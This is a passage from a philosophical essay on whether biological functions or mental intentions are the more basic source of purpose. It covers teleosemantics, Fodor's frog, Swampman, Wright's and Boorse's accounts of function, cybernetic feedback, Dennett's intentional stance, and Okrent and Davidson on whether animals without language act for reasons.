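In people, desires supply the ends. Papineau says that a desire's own job is to bring about the result that would satisfy it. A desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good. The woman's desire for tea, then, has the function of getting her tea. Another state of her brain leads her to fill the kettle, which will get her tea only if there is tea in the cupboard. So that state is the belief that there is tea in the cupboard. If the belief is true, the action it guides succeeds. (Success also depends on the electricity, so the theory needs some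 way to give each belief its own share of the conditions.)

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan compares desires to blueprints. A desire's function is to bring about its own fulfilment, though it may not often do so. She classifies beliefs less directly, by the conditions that must hold in the world for them to help the rest of the system function in the normal way.

One might object that evolution favours useful beliefs, not true ones. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and luckily finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but the false belief has not performed its own function of fitting behaviour to where the water is. He finds it harder to deal with beliefs that are useful because they are false. Suppose most people overrate their social standing and this keeps them enterprising. Papineau replies that such a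 belief has two functions. It keeps up morale and, like other beliefs, guides people towards whatever they want. It has to be true to perform the second function. Somebody who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, wrongly thinking that she is popular, will not get the money.

Beliefs and desires are harder to separate in simple animals. Many teleosemanticists think that simple representations both describe and command, so that one state in a frog might mean both that there is a fly and that the frog should catch it. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this view, combined with the central claims of teleosemantics, implies that every representation does both. That would be a problem for a theory that uses desires to fix the content of beliefs.

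### Desires that no ancestor had

Natural selection cannot have favoured a desire for tea in ancestors who had never come across tea. Millikan answers that such a desire can have a derived function, which it gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's skin, for example, has a mechanism whose function is to match the colour of whatever the animal is sitting on. On a branch of an unusual brown, the mechanism produces that brown, and the colour then has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been quite that colour before. Similarly, ducklings inherit a mechanism for learning what their mother looks like. In one duckling, it produces a memory whose function is to help that duckling recognise its own mother, and perhaps no earlier memory has had that function.

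People likewise inherit ways of forming concepts from experience and desires from those concepts. The woman's experience of tea corresponds to the branch. It leads the system to produce a new desire whose function is to get her tea.

The account of the chameleon's skin is harder to apply to desires. A biologist can work out the right colour for a chameleon by looking at the branch, but it is less clear what the right desire is for somebody with a given experience. If it were whatever would help her to reproduce, a woman's desire never to have children would be hard to explain, because satisfying it defeats the end for which the system evolved. Millikan lists harmful desires among the ways in which cognitive systems fail. That may be true of this one, but it doesn't explain why the desire is for childlessness. Papineau's idea that each part has a job of its own explains this better. The desire-forming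 system works by setting up states that steer people towards particular results, and it could have spread because enough of those results were useful. Each desire then has the function of bringing about its own result, useful or not.

New thoughts can get functions in the same way. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which he doubts anybody had before he wrote it down. He compares it to a bee's dance that indicates nectar at a distance and in a direction that no dance has indicated before. The dance gets its function from the whole system for indicating places. But the concepts of a table and a toothpick need functions too, and no genes spread because they gave people the concept of a toothpick. For these, Papineau appeals to non-genetic inheritance and to learning, which, like natural selection, can keep what works and drop what doesn't.

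### Whether this puts organisms first

If teleosemantics is right, functions that come from selection make the woman's desire a desire for tea. Her heart's function does not depend on any desire, so the purposes of organisms would be metaphysically prior to those of minds.

Millikan offers a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people mean by the word, as her comparison with water and H₂O implies. People can call a screwdriver a tool for driving screws without thinking about evolution, and can think that a friend knows it is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of her brain. So a teleosemanticist can accept what Woodfield says about the meaning of "in order to". Even if nobody could understand what a heart is for without first understanding what it is to want something, wanting could still depend on functions.

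A theory of this kind can turn out to be false. Millikan notes that jade proved to be two different minerals. "Function" might also have covered several unrelated things, but she claims that hearts, words, tools and deliberate actions do share the right sort of history. Neander thinks Millikan was wrong to give up conceptual analysis, and defends the selected-effect account as an analysis of what biologists mean by "function". If Neander is right, biologists, at least, have a concept of function that makes no reference to minds, and this counts against the conceptual priority of intentions as well.

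Millikan's teleosemantics challenges the argument that purposes belong first to minds. Ducasse thought a desire could explain an action because it was a cause, whereas the heart had nothing comparable. On Millikan's view, a state of the woman's brain does make her arm move. But it is a desire for *tea* partly because of its history, and having a certain history is not a causal power. She concludes that reasons are not causes *as* reasons. She thinks that explaining an action by a reason shows how the action fits the proper working of a system, as when somebody says that a washing machine's door is locked because the machine hasn't finished spinning. If she is right, desires have no advantage over hearts in this respect. Many philosophers will find this hard to accept, since it seems obvious that the woman reached for the kettle because tea was what she wanted.

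In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), Millikan claims that there is no interesting theoretical line between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* replies with biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which concern how something works now, and ultimate ones, which concern why it evolved. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them may both have functions, but argues that intentions have purposes in the proximate sense and the mechanisms have them in the ultimate sense, so proximate purposes do not reduce to ultimate ones. This is a good reason to keep the two explanations apart, but it doesn't show that there could be intentions without functions, which someone who denies that functions are metaphysically prior would need to show.

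### Fodor and the frog

A frog snaps at flies, but also at specks of dirt or any other small dark thing that moves past. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what the brain state that triggers the snap means. Small dark moving things were usually flies where frogs evolved, so a mechanism for catching one also caught the other. A frog that swallows dirt has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark thing". Fodor thought that a history of selection could not determine which of the two it means.

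Fodor later turned this into an argument against the theory of natural selection itself. Stevan Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* sets out the argument. Animal breeders often get several traits together, but we can find out which one a breeder was selecting for by asking her. Natural selection has no mind, so there is nothing to find out. The argument concludes that only minds can select *for* anything, so there would be no fact about whether selection had favoured hearts for pumping or for the thumping that came with it.

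Elliott Sober had already answered part of this with the example of a toy. Balls of different sizes fall down a tube through layers of progressively smaller holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. There is selection *of* green balls, because green balls end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small ones, because their size got them through the holes. Nothing in the tube has to prefer small balls for this to be true. Likewise, a flying fish that leaps out of the water always falls back, but only the leap helps it to escape. The commentary *Fodor's Folly* (2007), which takes the fish example from the biologist George Williams, objects to the phrase "selected for" because it suggests forethought, but the leap would still be what helped the fish escape if biologists stopped using the phrase.

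Fodor replies that to say size determined which balls got through is to say that a small red ball would have got through too. But the toy contains no small red balls, and none of our ancestors had silent hearts that pumped. Something that never existed, he argues, cannot have affected selection. This is true, but Sober doesn't need the red ball or the silent heart to have had any effect. The holes let balls through because of their size whether or not anyone ever puts in a small red one, and imagining the red ball is just a way to find out which property mattered.

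The comparison with the toy resolves the case of the heart but not that of the frog. A ball's greenness does nothing to get it through a hole, whereas a fly's small size and dark color help the frog eat, because they trigger its tongue. The fact that it is a fly also helps, because flies are nourishing. Both properties helped feed the frog's ancestors, so the distinction between selection of and selection for doesn't favor either one.

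Papineau takes the frog's state to mean "fly", because on his theory content depends on what makes behaviour succeed, and a frog gains nothing from swallowing dirt. But a fly also does the frog no good unless it reaches the stomach and is digested. This raises the question of why the state doesn't mean "stomach filler", "food", or even "something that will help me reproduce". Papineau answers with an idea from Neander. If the blood lacks oxygen, the lungs may be at fault rather than the heart, so the heart's own job is only to pump. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job if it catches a fly, even if the frog fails to digest it.

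Neander used the same idea and reached the other conclusion. She argued that the frog's state means "small dark thing", because a frog that snaps at a passing speck of mud may have nothing wrong with it. Papineau, who once thought that the state had no definite content, replies that a healthy part can fail because its surroundings are unhelpful. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem, and proposes another solution.

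The same problem arises in a simpler form with bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can draw them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. The magnets have given a false indication if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north. Fred Dretske, who used the example, suggested at one stage that a creature represents a thing, rather than the signs of it, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing.

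That suggestion may ask too much, but the number of connections a state has does make a difference. Papineau cites evidence that frogs use one channel of visual information to catch prey, another to avoid obstacles and a third to escape from looming threats, and that damage to the visual system can remove one ability and leave the others. Frogs seem to have no common stock of information that different desires could draw on. The woman's belief about the tea, by contrast, can lead her to fill the kettle, offer a guest a cup, or leave tea off a shopping list. These actions will all work out if there is tea in the cupboard, but not if there is only something that looks like tea. A state with so many uses has much less room for rival contents. A frog's state has few uses, and there may be no fact about whether it means "fly" or "food". This would be a defect in a theory that promised every creature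 definite ends, but it doesn't make the frog's ends depend on anyone else's mind.

Fodor's larger claim would support the intentional-first view more strongly. If only minds could distinguish traits that always occur together, then hearts would either get their definite functions from being picked out by some mind or have none. But Fodor would also need minds to get their own definite contents without help from selection. On his theory of content, dirt can trigger the thought of a fly only because flies do, and not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose perceptual systems are working properly. Unless Fodor could explain "working properly" without appealing to functions, he would be relying on the notion he hoped to avoid.

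### Davidson's double

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, scattered molecules form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who published the example in 1987. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. He has no ancestors, and he is not a copy in Millikan's sense, because nothing about Davidson explains why Swampman exists. On her account, his heart is not for pumping blood, and nothing in his head is about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of its author's naturalist colleagues, in which the Swampman example was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

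Millikan accepts the result. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. In the real world, she says, nothing as complicated as a human body has ever come about without the right kind of history, so we can rely on the complexity as a sign of the history. We rely on litmus paper turning red as a sign of acid in the same way, though turning litmus red is not what makes something an acid. She adds that her view would be the same if such a creature really existed on some planet.

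Papineau used to say much the same, but he now gives a different answer. He says teleosemantics is a theory of what representation consists in in the actual world, so an imaginary case has no more bearing on it than imaginary water has on chemistry. If a real Swampman turned up, however, teleosemantics would be false, because creatures that represent things would not all share a history of selection. This makes the theory easier to believe, but it also raises the question of why the history matters, since we could predict when Swampman would get what he was after just as well as we could for Davidson. Papineau replies with a comparison to watches. We would gain nothing by dropping the requirement that watches be designed, since they always are, and we need to know what their parts are for to understand how they work. He grants that this is a point about how people investigate things, so a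 critic who wants to know what thinking consists in can accept all of it.

In a less fantastic test case from Nguyen, Alice builds a cell, Steve, falsely believing that the part that runs his metabolism is for storing information. By Millikan's second condition, a maker's intentions can give a thing its function, so this part would be for storing information, even though Steve would die if it stopped running his metabolism. Millikan could appeal to her first condition if Alice's recipe had survived because earlier cells made from it stayed alive, but not if the recipe were new.

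Neither case gives much support to the intentional-first view. Swampman's body starts maintaining itself at once, and his heart contributes to this, so on the organisational account his heart has a function from the beginning. People who trust their intuitions about him therefore have a reason to prefer one organism-first theory to another. To support the intentional-first view, Swampman would need to have thoughts while his heart had no function. Searle could say that he does, since Swampman would presumably be conscious. But Millikan reports that many people find it obvious that a double would have all the same functions as the original, and that intuition covers his heart as well as his mind.

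### Whose purposes selection creates

Javier González de Prado Salas grants that selection can create purposes, but asks what has them. If a heart pumps badly, natural selection does not correct it. The animal may die or leave fewer young, which changes the make-up of later generations. He concludes that any purposes natural selection creates belong to the lineage, the chain of hearts or animals that reproduce one another. The woman's purpose in filling the kettle, however, is her own. If a lineage is the wrong kind of thing to have such a purpose, evolutionary history will not explain her intention.

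*The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (2024) makes the related complaint that evolutionary explanations concern types and are incomplete when the thing to explain is an individual. Similarly, auditions explain why a choir is full of good singers, but not why Anna, one of those singers, can sing.

Millikan would accept part of this. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, she describes the subject of her kind of psychology as a cycle of lives running through many generations, with the animal on the laboratory table as only one stage. But she thinks a standard that comes from a long history can apply to a single case. A child who pronounces "sin" like "thin" has mispronounced "sin", even though the word is far older than she is. González de Prado Salas could object that adults correct children, whereas nothing corrects a heart. But the child would have mispronounced the word even if nobody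 had been listening.

The selected-effect theory can also use selective processes other than natural selection to explain purposes. When an animal learns by trial and error, it repeats what worked and stops doing what didn't, so the process acts on the same individual that succeeded or failed. Dretske and Papineau both accept that such learning can create functions. Garson suggests that selection also takes place among the connections in a brain, if selection requires only that some last and others disappear, not that any reproduce. González de Prado and Saborido (2023) also argue that natural selection is not the only selective process that matters in biology. If they are right, a selected-effect theory can attribute purposes to individuals, but it has to rely less on evolution and more on what happens during an individual's life.

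The lineage objection therefore weakens the version of the organism-first view on which evolutionary history alone is the source of purposes. It may also weaken organisational theories, which González de Prado Salas thinks face related difficulties. The objection would help the intentional-first view only if nothing simpler than a represented end could correct what an individual does. Sea slugs make this doubtful, because they bite more often after biting has brought them a reward, and it is hard to believe that they do so because they have the reward in mind.

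## Views on which neither comes first

Some philosophers look for a single pattern that fits both the purposes of organisms and the purposes of agents, rather than deriving either from the other. A sea slug that bites more often after a reward seems to bite for the sake of food, and a woman who goes back to a café because the tea was good seems to go for the sake of tea. A pattern that fits both cases would suggest that neither kind of purpose comes first.

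A shared pattern doesn't show that neither kind of purpose comes first. Bread dough and the sourdough starter used to make it both contain yeast in the same sense, but the dough got its yeast from the starter. Similarly, hearts and intentions could fit one definition of purpose even if intentions depended on biological functions. If the definition mentions neither minds nor organisms, neither kind of purpose has conceptual priority. To rule out metaphysical priority too, defenders of this view have to show that each kind could exist without the other.

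### Wright's formula

Larry Wright gave the best-known definition of this sort in his 1973 article *Functions*. The function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z;
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A kettle has a spout because spouts pour neatly, and the neat pouring results from having the spout. In the same way, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having hearts. Wright's matching formula for behaviour is that an agent does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and happens because it tends to bring about G. The woman fills her kettle because filling it tends to lead to tea. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, also finds this formula in Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964).

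"Because" refers to a different history in each case. Someone who knew about pouring put the spout on the kettle, natural selection preserved hearts, and the woman has made tea before. Wright thinks these are different ways for the same relation to hold. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says that much of the later literature refines this idea, although several of the philosophers involved would deny it.

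The two formulas can give different ends for the same behaviour. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright said that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since they respond to artificial lights, but that the movement's function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. *Goal attributions in biology* corrects his account of the function, since the movement probably helps plankton avoid predators, but accepts that a behaviour's goal and function can differ.

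Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional action fits Wright's formula. If there is no tea in the cupboard, filling the kettle does not tend to lead to tea, so the woman can't be filling it because it tends to lead to tea. Wright could answer that filling kettles usually leads to tea, and that this is how she learned to do it. But Nissen also points to goals that nobody could reach. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible, so nothing he did tended to bring it about. He acted because he believed his efforts would succeed. If Wright adds a clause about belief to cover Hobbes, he needs separate formulas for minds and hearts, and loses the pattern they were meant to share.

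### Boorse's hornet

Christopher Boorse's *Wright on Functions* (1976) also criticised the formula, by describing things that satisfy it but have no function. In one example, a hornet buzzing in a woodshed frightens a farmer so much that he never goes in to kill it. The farmer's fright is a consequence of the hornet's being there, and the hornet is still there because it frightens him, but frightening farmers is not its function. In another, a man's obesity keeps him from exercising, and he stays obese because he doesn't exercise, but preventing exercise is not the function of his obesity. In a third, a scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula releasing gas is its function.

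A selected-effect account can exclude all three, because none is a copy of earlier hornets, bodies or leaks that lasted for the same reason. Boorse instead said that a part has a function if it contributes to a goal of some goal-directed system. A kettle contributes to a woman's goal of making tea, and her heart contributes to her body's goal of staying alive. The leak contributes to no such goal. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, call Boorse's kind of view a goal theory and describe their own theory as its cousin.

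Boorse's theory does not make functions depend on history. He said that if we discovered that lions had sprung into existence by an enormous accident, we would not conclude that their organs had no functions. *What really lives in the swamp* (2025) lists his article among the early versions of the Swampman example. But a goal theory explains functions by goals, so it can give minds and organisms equal priority only if its account of goals does too.

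### The cat at the empty mousehole

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had proposed such an account in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They held that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system receives signals about how far it is from its goal and acts to reduce the difference. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

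The definition applies equally to a homing torpedo, a cat chasing a mouse and a person lifting a glass. As evidence that hands and machines work alike, Rosenblueth and colleagues described patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient tries to lift a glass of water, his hand overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and swings more and more widely until the water spills. A badly adjusted feedback device swings in the same way. The comparison supports the claim that feedback guides the hand, but it doesn't show that feedback gives the movement a purpose.

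Israel Scheffler objected that a cat can wait for a mouse at an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send signals. One reply is that she would pounce if a mouse appeared. But she would also get up if somebody put down a saucer of milk, and she is not waiting for milk.

A better reply starts from Yin's argument in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive. A thermostat keeps its setting when the boiler is broken, and the cat might similarly compare what she perceives with an inner standard that only a mouse would meet. This explains how she can seek a mouse that isn't there, but now an inner state specifies the end. Defenders of the intentional-first view could say that this is what they meant by a represented end.

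Ernst Mayr also looked inside the organism for what goal-directed processes have in common. He thought that an evolved program guides every such process, whether a bacterium's swim or the growth of an embryo, and specifies its endpoint in advance. He treated deliberate human action as another kind of goal-directed behaviour. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Samir Okasha objects that genes respond too much to their surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. He thinks that an inner representation of the goal is a more promising common feature, since cognitive scientists already accept representations that are not conscious.

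If Okasha's suggestion works, purposes depend on representations, which can exist outside conscious minds. But the suggestion may not cover every case. For a tadpole's development into a frog to have a purpose, something in the tadpole, presumably its genes, would have to represent the adult frog. The suggestion also leaves open whether either kind of purpose comes first. If Millikan and Papineau are right that a state represents something because of its biological function, the purposes of organisms come first. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the suggestion needs an account of representation that doesn't rely on functions.

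Ernest Nagel tried to explain goal-directedness without inner representations. On his account, a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and it compensates for disturbances. To exclude a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, he added that the things that compensate for each other must be able to vary independently. The kidneys can remove more or less water whatever the muscles are doing, but the force that pushes a marble back depends entirely on how far up the side it is. Okasha replies that we call human action purposive because the person has an end in mind, not because it meets these conditions. People often give up or change their minds when something gets in their way, and their actions still had a purpose.

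### Guidance from outside

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against forcing questions about teleology into either-or choices. On their theory, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that guides it. A bacterium, for example, swims in a cloud of dissolved sugar that is denser near its source. If something knocks the bacterium off course, it is usually still inside the cloud, so the sugar can guide it again. This explains how the bacterium recovers from disturbances and why it can start from many places. Because the cloud already exists, no future state has to cause the bacterium's behaviour.

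McShea extends the idea to minds by treating wants as large-scale states of the brain. A want outlasts many thoughts and movements, and it guides them much as the cloud of sugar guides the bacterium. The woman's desire for tea could guide her to the cupboard in this way even if the cupboard were empty.

However, a field seems unable to determine a goal by itself. The Earth's magnetic field helps guide young sea turtles out to sea, and years later it helps guide the females back to lay their eggs. The field is much the same both times, but the turtles are going to different places, so the difference must be in the turtles. It is also doubtful that a cloud of sugar outside a bacterium and a desire inside a brain are fields in the same sense. If they are not, the theory is two explanations under one name. The theory also seems to imply that a marble in a bowl has a goal, at least to a small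 degree, because the marble is inside a gravitational field.

### Bedau on what is good

Bedau thinks Wright's formula leaves out value. On his view, an end explains something only if the end is good. One of his examples is a stick that floats down a stream, catches on a rock, and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash is a consequence of the stick's being there and also the reason it stays, so the stick satisfies Wright's formula. But staying there does the stick no good, so Bedau can deny that it stays in order to make a backwash. He can exclude Boorse's leaking hose for the same reason. The hornet is harder to exclude, since frightening the farmer keeps it alive, which is presumably good for it.

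Bedau requires a good end whether the purpose belongs to a mind or an organism. Tea is good for the woman who fills the kettle, and circulation is good for her body. Only filling the kettle is full-blooded teleology in his sense, since she does it partly because she thinks tea would be good.

But she may be wrong about what is good. If somebody had poisoned the tea, she would still have filled the kettle, and for the same purpose. If Bedau answers that an agent's end only has to seem good to her, then his condition for minds differs from his condition for hearts. His view would then be close to that of Woodfield, who gave different clauses for behaviour and organs.

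He also has to say what makes an end good. If things can be good or bad only for something alive, a defender of the organism-first view can accept his whole theory and say that life is the basis of both kinds of purpose. If things can be good only because somebody values them, minds come first. The two kinds of purpose are equally basic only if some things are good in a way that depends on neither life nor anybody's valuing them.

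### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett begins with how we predict things. We can use the physics of a kettle's element to predict that the kettle will get hot, which he calls taking the physical stance. We can also predict that it will switch itself off because it is made to, which is the design stance. To predict the woman, we usually take the intentional stance. We work out what she ought to believe, given what she has seen, and what she ought to want, and we expect her to do what would make sense given both.

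The stance also works on cats and, in a limited way, on bacteria. It adds nothing to our predictions about a lectern. We could say the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, but we would have expected it to stay put anyway. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance picks out a pattern in what people do, and that this pattern exists whether or not anybody finds it useful to attribute beliefs to them. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside with a man and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the paths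 of an enormous number of particles, and it would think the human's success miraculous because it has missed the pattern.

So far, Dennett treats minds and organisms alike, but he also makes a claim about where our intentionality comes from. In one of his examples, someone takes a vending machine that accepts American quarters to Panama, where it also accepts quarter-balboa coins of the same size. At first, accepting one is a mistake. Once the owners start using the machine for the local coins, accepting one is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the content of human thoughts similarly depends on what natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature, fitted them to do.

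That claim sounds like an organism-first view, since if our intentions get their content from natural selection, something biological makes them intentions. But Dennett describes natural selection from the intentional stance, as if it had reasons for its choices. Understanding those "reasons" requires already knowing what it is to have a reason, so his view is closer to an intentional-first view about concepts. Critics such as Searle would say that deriving our real intentions from Mother Nature's imaginary ones doesn't help. Dennett replies that there is no sharp line between really having intentions and behaving as if one had them.

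Dennett's reply makes the intentional stance neutral between minds and organisms, but it leaves the claim about natural selection in place. A vending machine's content depends on how its owners use it, but the owners don't depend on the machine. If our content depends on natural selection in the same way, that dependence is also one-way. On metaphysical priority, then, Dennett belongs with Millikan and the other defenders of the organism-first view. He holds a neither-first view only about method, since he predicts the behaviour of people and bacteria in the same way.

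### When wants earn their place

In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), Jonathan Bennett agreed with Dennett that it was too early to give up explaining animal behaviour by beliefs and desires, but he feared that Dennett's paper would do more harm than good. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he holds that such explanations are legitimate only when a single account in terms of thoughts and wants covers the behaviour and no single mechanism accounts for all of it.

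A thermostat fails this test. It switches the heating on whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and off whenever it rises to 70. Once we know this, saying that it wants the room to be at 68 explains nothing more. A fox hunting rabbits, by contrast, runs, digs, swims or keeps still in response to various sights, sounds and smells. These signals are alike in that each is evidence that some action will get the fox a rabbit. A physiologist could explain each movement separately, but would have no single mechanism to cover just these movements. If we know what the fox wants, we can predict that it will go after the next rabbit somehow.

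Bennett's test allows for degrees, since an animal might use two mechanisms or two thousand. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that if one kind of signal always triggers one kind of movement, as perhaps with a chameleon's tongue, few people would insist that the animal thinks about flies. If many different signals trigger the movement, the animal passes the test. A bacterium probably does badly on the test, because its receptors for different chemicals feed into a shared pathway that controls how often it changes direction.

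The condition is not quite enough for an explanation, because many mechanisms might serve the same end by coincidence. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. The cities all happen to divide their local government into wards, but this doesn't explain why he hates any of them, and gives us no reason to think he will hate the next city with wards. Similarly, an animal's ways of getting food give us reason to expect another only if they are there *because* they get food. This connection can come from evolution, learning, or a designer who put the mechanisms in for that purpose.

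Unlike Dennett, Bennett doesn't think we need evolution to find out what an animal wants. He imagines an animal born, by a wildly improbable mutation, with many mechanisms for reaching a goal that its parents lacked. If it can also learn from experience, we can predict that it will find new ways to reach the goal, so the goal explains what it does even though natural selection never favoured that goal in its ancestors. This is a good reason to doubt that every want gets its object from selection. It doesn't show that wants are independent of biology, because the animal inherited its ability to learn and is still a living thing. To show that, Bennett would need a case in which learning or design supplied the connection and nothing in the explanation relied on the functions or goals of an organism.

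### One word and three practices

Perhaps there is no common pattern. *Goal attributions in biology* distinguishes three contexts in which biologists say that organisms have goals, and argues that biologists use the word "goal" differently in each.

The first is the debate to which Mayr and Nagel contributed. They counted a tadpole's development, the control of body temperature, a salmon's journey and a person writing an article as goal-directed, and looked for what these had in common. Okasha doubts that such processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share some important nature that science could discover. We could know how a salmon finds its stream and still know nothing about how a salamander regrows a leg. He suggests that we may group these processes together only because they all remind us of somebody pursuing an aim. Of the 14,105 articles he found that use "goal-directed"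 or "goal-directedness" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, only 198 were in biology journals.

In the second context, researchers who study animal minds ask whether an animal's behaviour comes from a mental representation of its goal. They contrast this behaviour with simple instincts, such as an insect's flight towards light, which Mayr and Nagel would have counted as goal-directed. Okasha thinks some animals probably have goals in this stricter sense, since humans have them and share much of their nervous system with other animals.

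The third context is evolutionary explanation. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. She is treating the function of the behaviour as if it were the bee's goal, without claiming that the bee has it in mind. So a bee that eats an egg may, without contradiction, have a goal in the first and third senses but not in the second.

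Talk of this third kind can be more than a figure of speech, because it works only if an organism's traits all serve one overall end. Okasha calls this unity of purpose. This unity partly fails in some male fruit flies, which carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y. This spreads the X chromosome but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. A parasite can have a similar effect. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, as the fluke needs. A biologist who asked what the fly or the ant was trying to achieve would be misled. Most organisms are unified enough for the question to be useful, a fact we could miss by listing the functions of their traits one at a time.

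A separatist can use these distinctions to argue that asking whether the goals of minds or of organisms come first is like asking whether river banks or savings banks come first. But the two kinds of bank are unrelated, whereas Okasha points out connections between his three contexts. In the third, biologists apply psychological words such as "want" and "try" to bees metaphorically, so the goals of minds are conceptually prior there. In the second, they use the same words literally, and it is an open question whether an animal could have wants without having needs as a living thing.

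## Whether acting for reasons requires a creature with natural goals

Mark Okrent's dog drops a chewy toy at a man's feet and nuzzles him until he throws it. Okrent says that the dog wants to play fetch and believes that this will start a game. Many philosophers would accept this only as a convenient way of talking. In their view, only a creature that can state a reason can act for one, so the dog has purposes only in our interpretation of it. Okrent argues instead that nobody could state a reason or follow a rule without already being the kind of creature that pursues ends. The two views can't both be right, even after we distinguish the senses of "first".

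### From reasons to language

In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent attributes the argument that a dog cannot act for reasons to Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson and Robert Brandom, and traces it back to Kant. Kant thought that everything in nature happens according to laws, but that only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. If someone acts merely to reach a goal, her reason depends on which desires she happens to have, and Kant thought such a reason could not truly bind anybody. On his view, to act for a real reason she has to accept a principle that would apply to any agent. Hegel objected that such principles were too abstract to guide anyone's actions, so later Kantians looked for them in the norms of a community, such as what a parent owes a child.

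Okrent reconstructs the argument in seven steps:

1. An agent's intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, are the states that can play an essential part in rational explanations of what it does.
2. The content of such a state depends on the part it plays in those explanations.
3. An agent is rational in action only if norms that it acknowledges, and conclusions that it draws from them, move it to act.
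4. An agent can acknowledge a norm only if it can make the norm explicit to itself.
5. It can make a norm explicit only by putting it into language.
6. So no creature without language is rational in action.
7. So no creature without language has intentional states of its own.

Okrent accepts the first two steps, and the third introduces the Kantian idea. Brandom adds that when people explain a dog's behaviour by its reasons, they supply those reasons themselves by treating the animal "as if it could act according to reasons it offers itself".

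The argument would give the intentional-first view a principle for deciding which creatures represent their ends, which Ducasse did not supply. On this principle, only speakers represent their ends. Anyone who accepts it and also thinks that every purpose depends on a represented end must deny that dogs have purposes, except in a derived sense.

Brandom's account of action does not by itself show that only creatures that make assertions can act. He says that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons, and that to offer a reason is to assert something. Okrent replies that this implies only that creatures that assert nothing could not understand what an action is. It may be appropriate to explain the dog's behaviour by a reason even though the dog never offers one, and even if no speaker had ever existed. In Brandom's terms, action would be sense dependent on assertion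 but not reference dependent on it. To exclude the dog, Brandom has to add that a reason is appropriate only when the agent has acknowledged it.

### Davidson on being wrong

Davidson reaches much the same conclusion without claiming that agents must act on rules. In *Turing's Test*, he holds that the only test of whether something thinks is whether a person could interpret it. *What Thought Requires* gives more of his grounds, beginning with the example of a fly. Behind its wings, a fly has a pair of small organs that work as gyroscopes. They are connected to its eyes and help control its wing muscles, so the fly dodges the swatter with great precision. Davidson doesn't count any of this as thought, because an animal can respond to fine differences, and stay alive by doing so, without judging that anything is the case.

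In his view, having a concept means judging that things fall under it. If a tendency to seek warmth were enough to have the concept of warmth, earthworms and sunflowers would have concepts. Concepts also depend on one another. A horse can tell people from other animals, but having the concept of a man also requires knowing that fathers are men and that every man has a mother.

Davidson's main argument is that a creature that cannot think it may be wrong "has no concepts, no thoughts". An experimenter can train an octopus to respond differently to the letters V and W. If it later treats a V as it learned to treat a W, we may call this a mistake, but we are relying on our own way of sorting shapes. Davidson takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that whatever the octopus does fits some rule. He concludes that, to have concepts, the octopus itself would have to be able to recognise an error.

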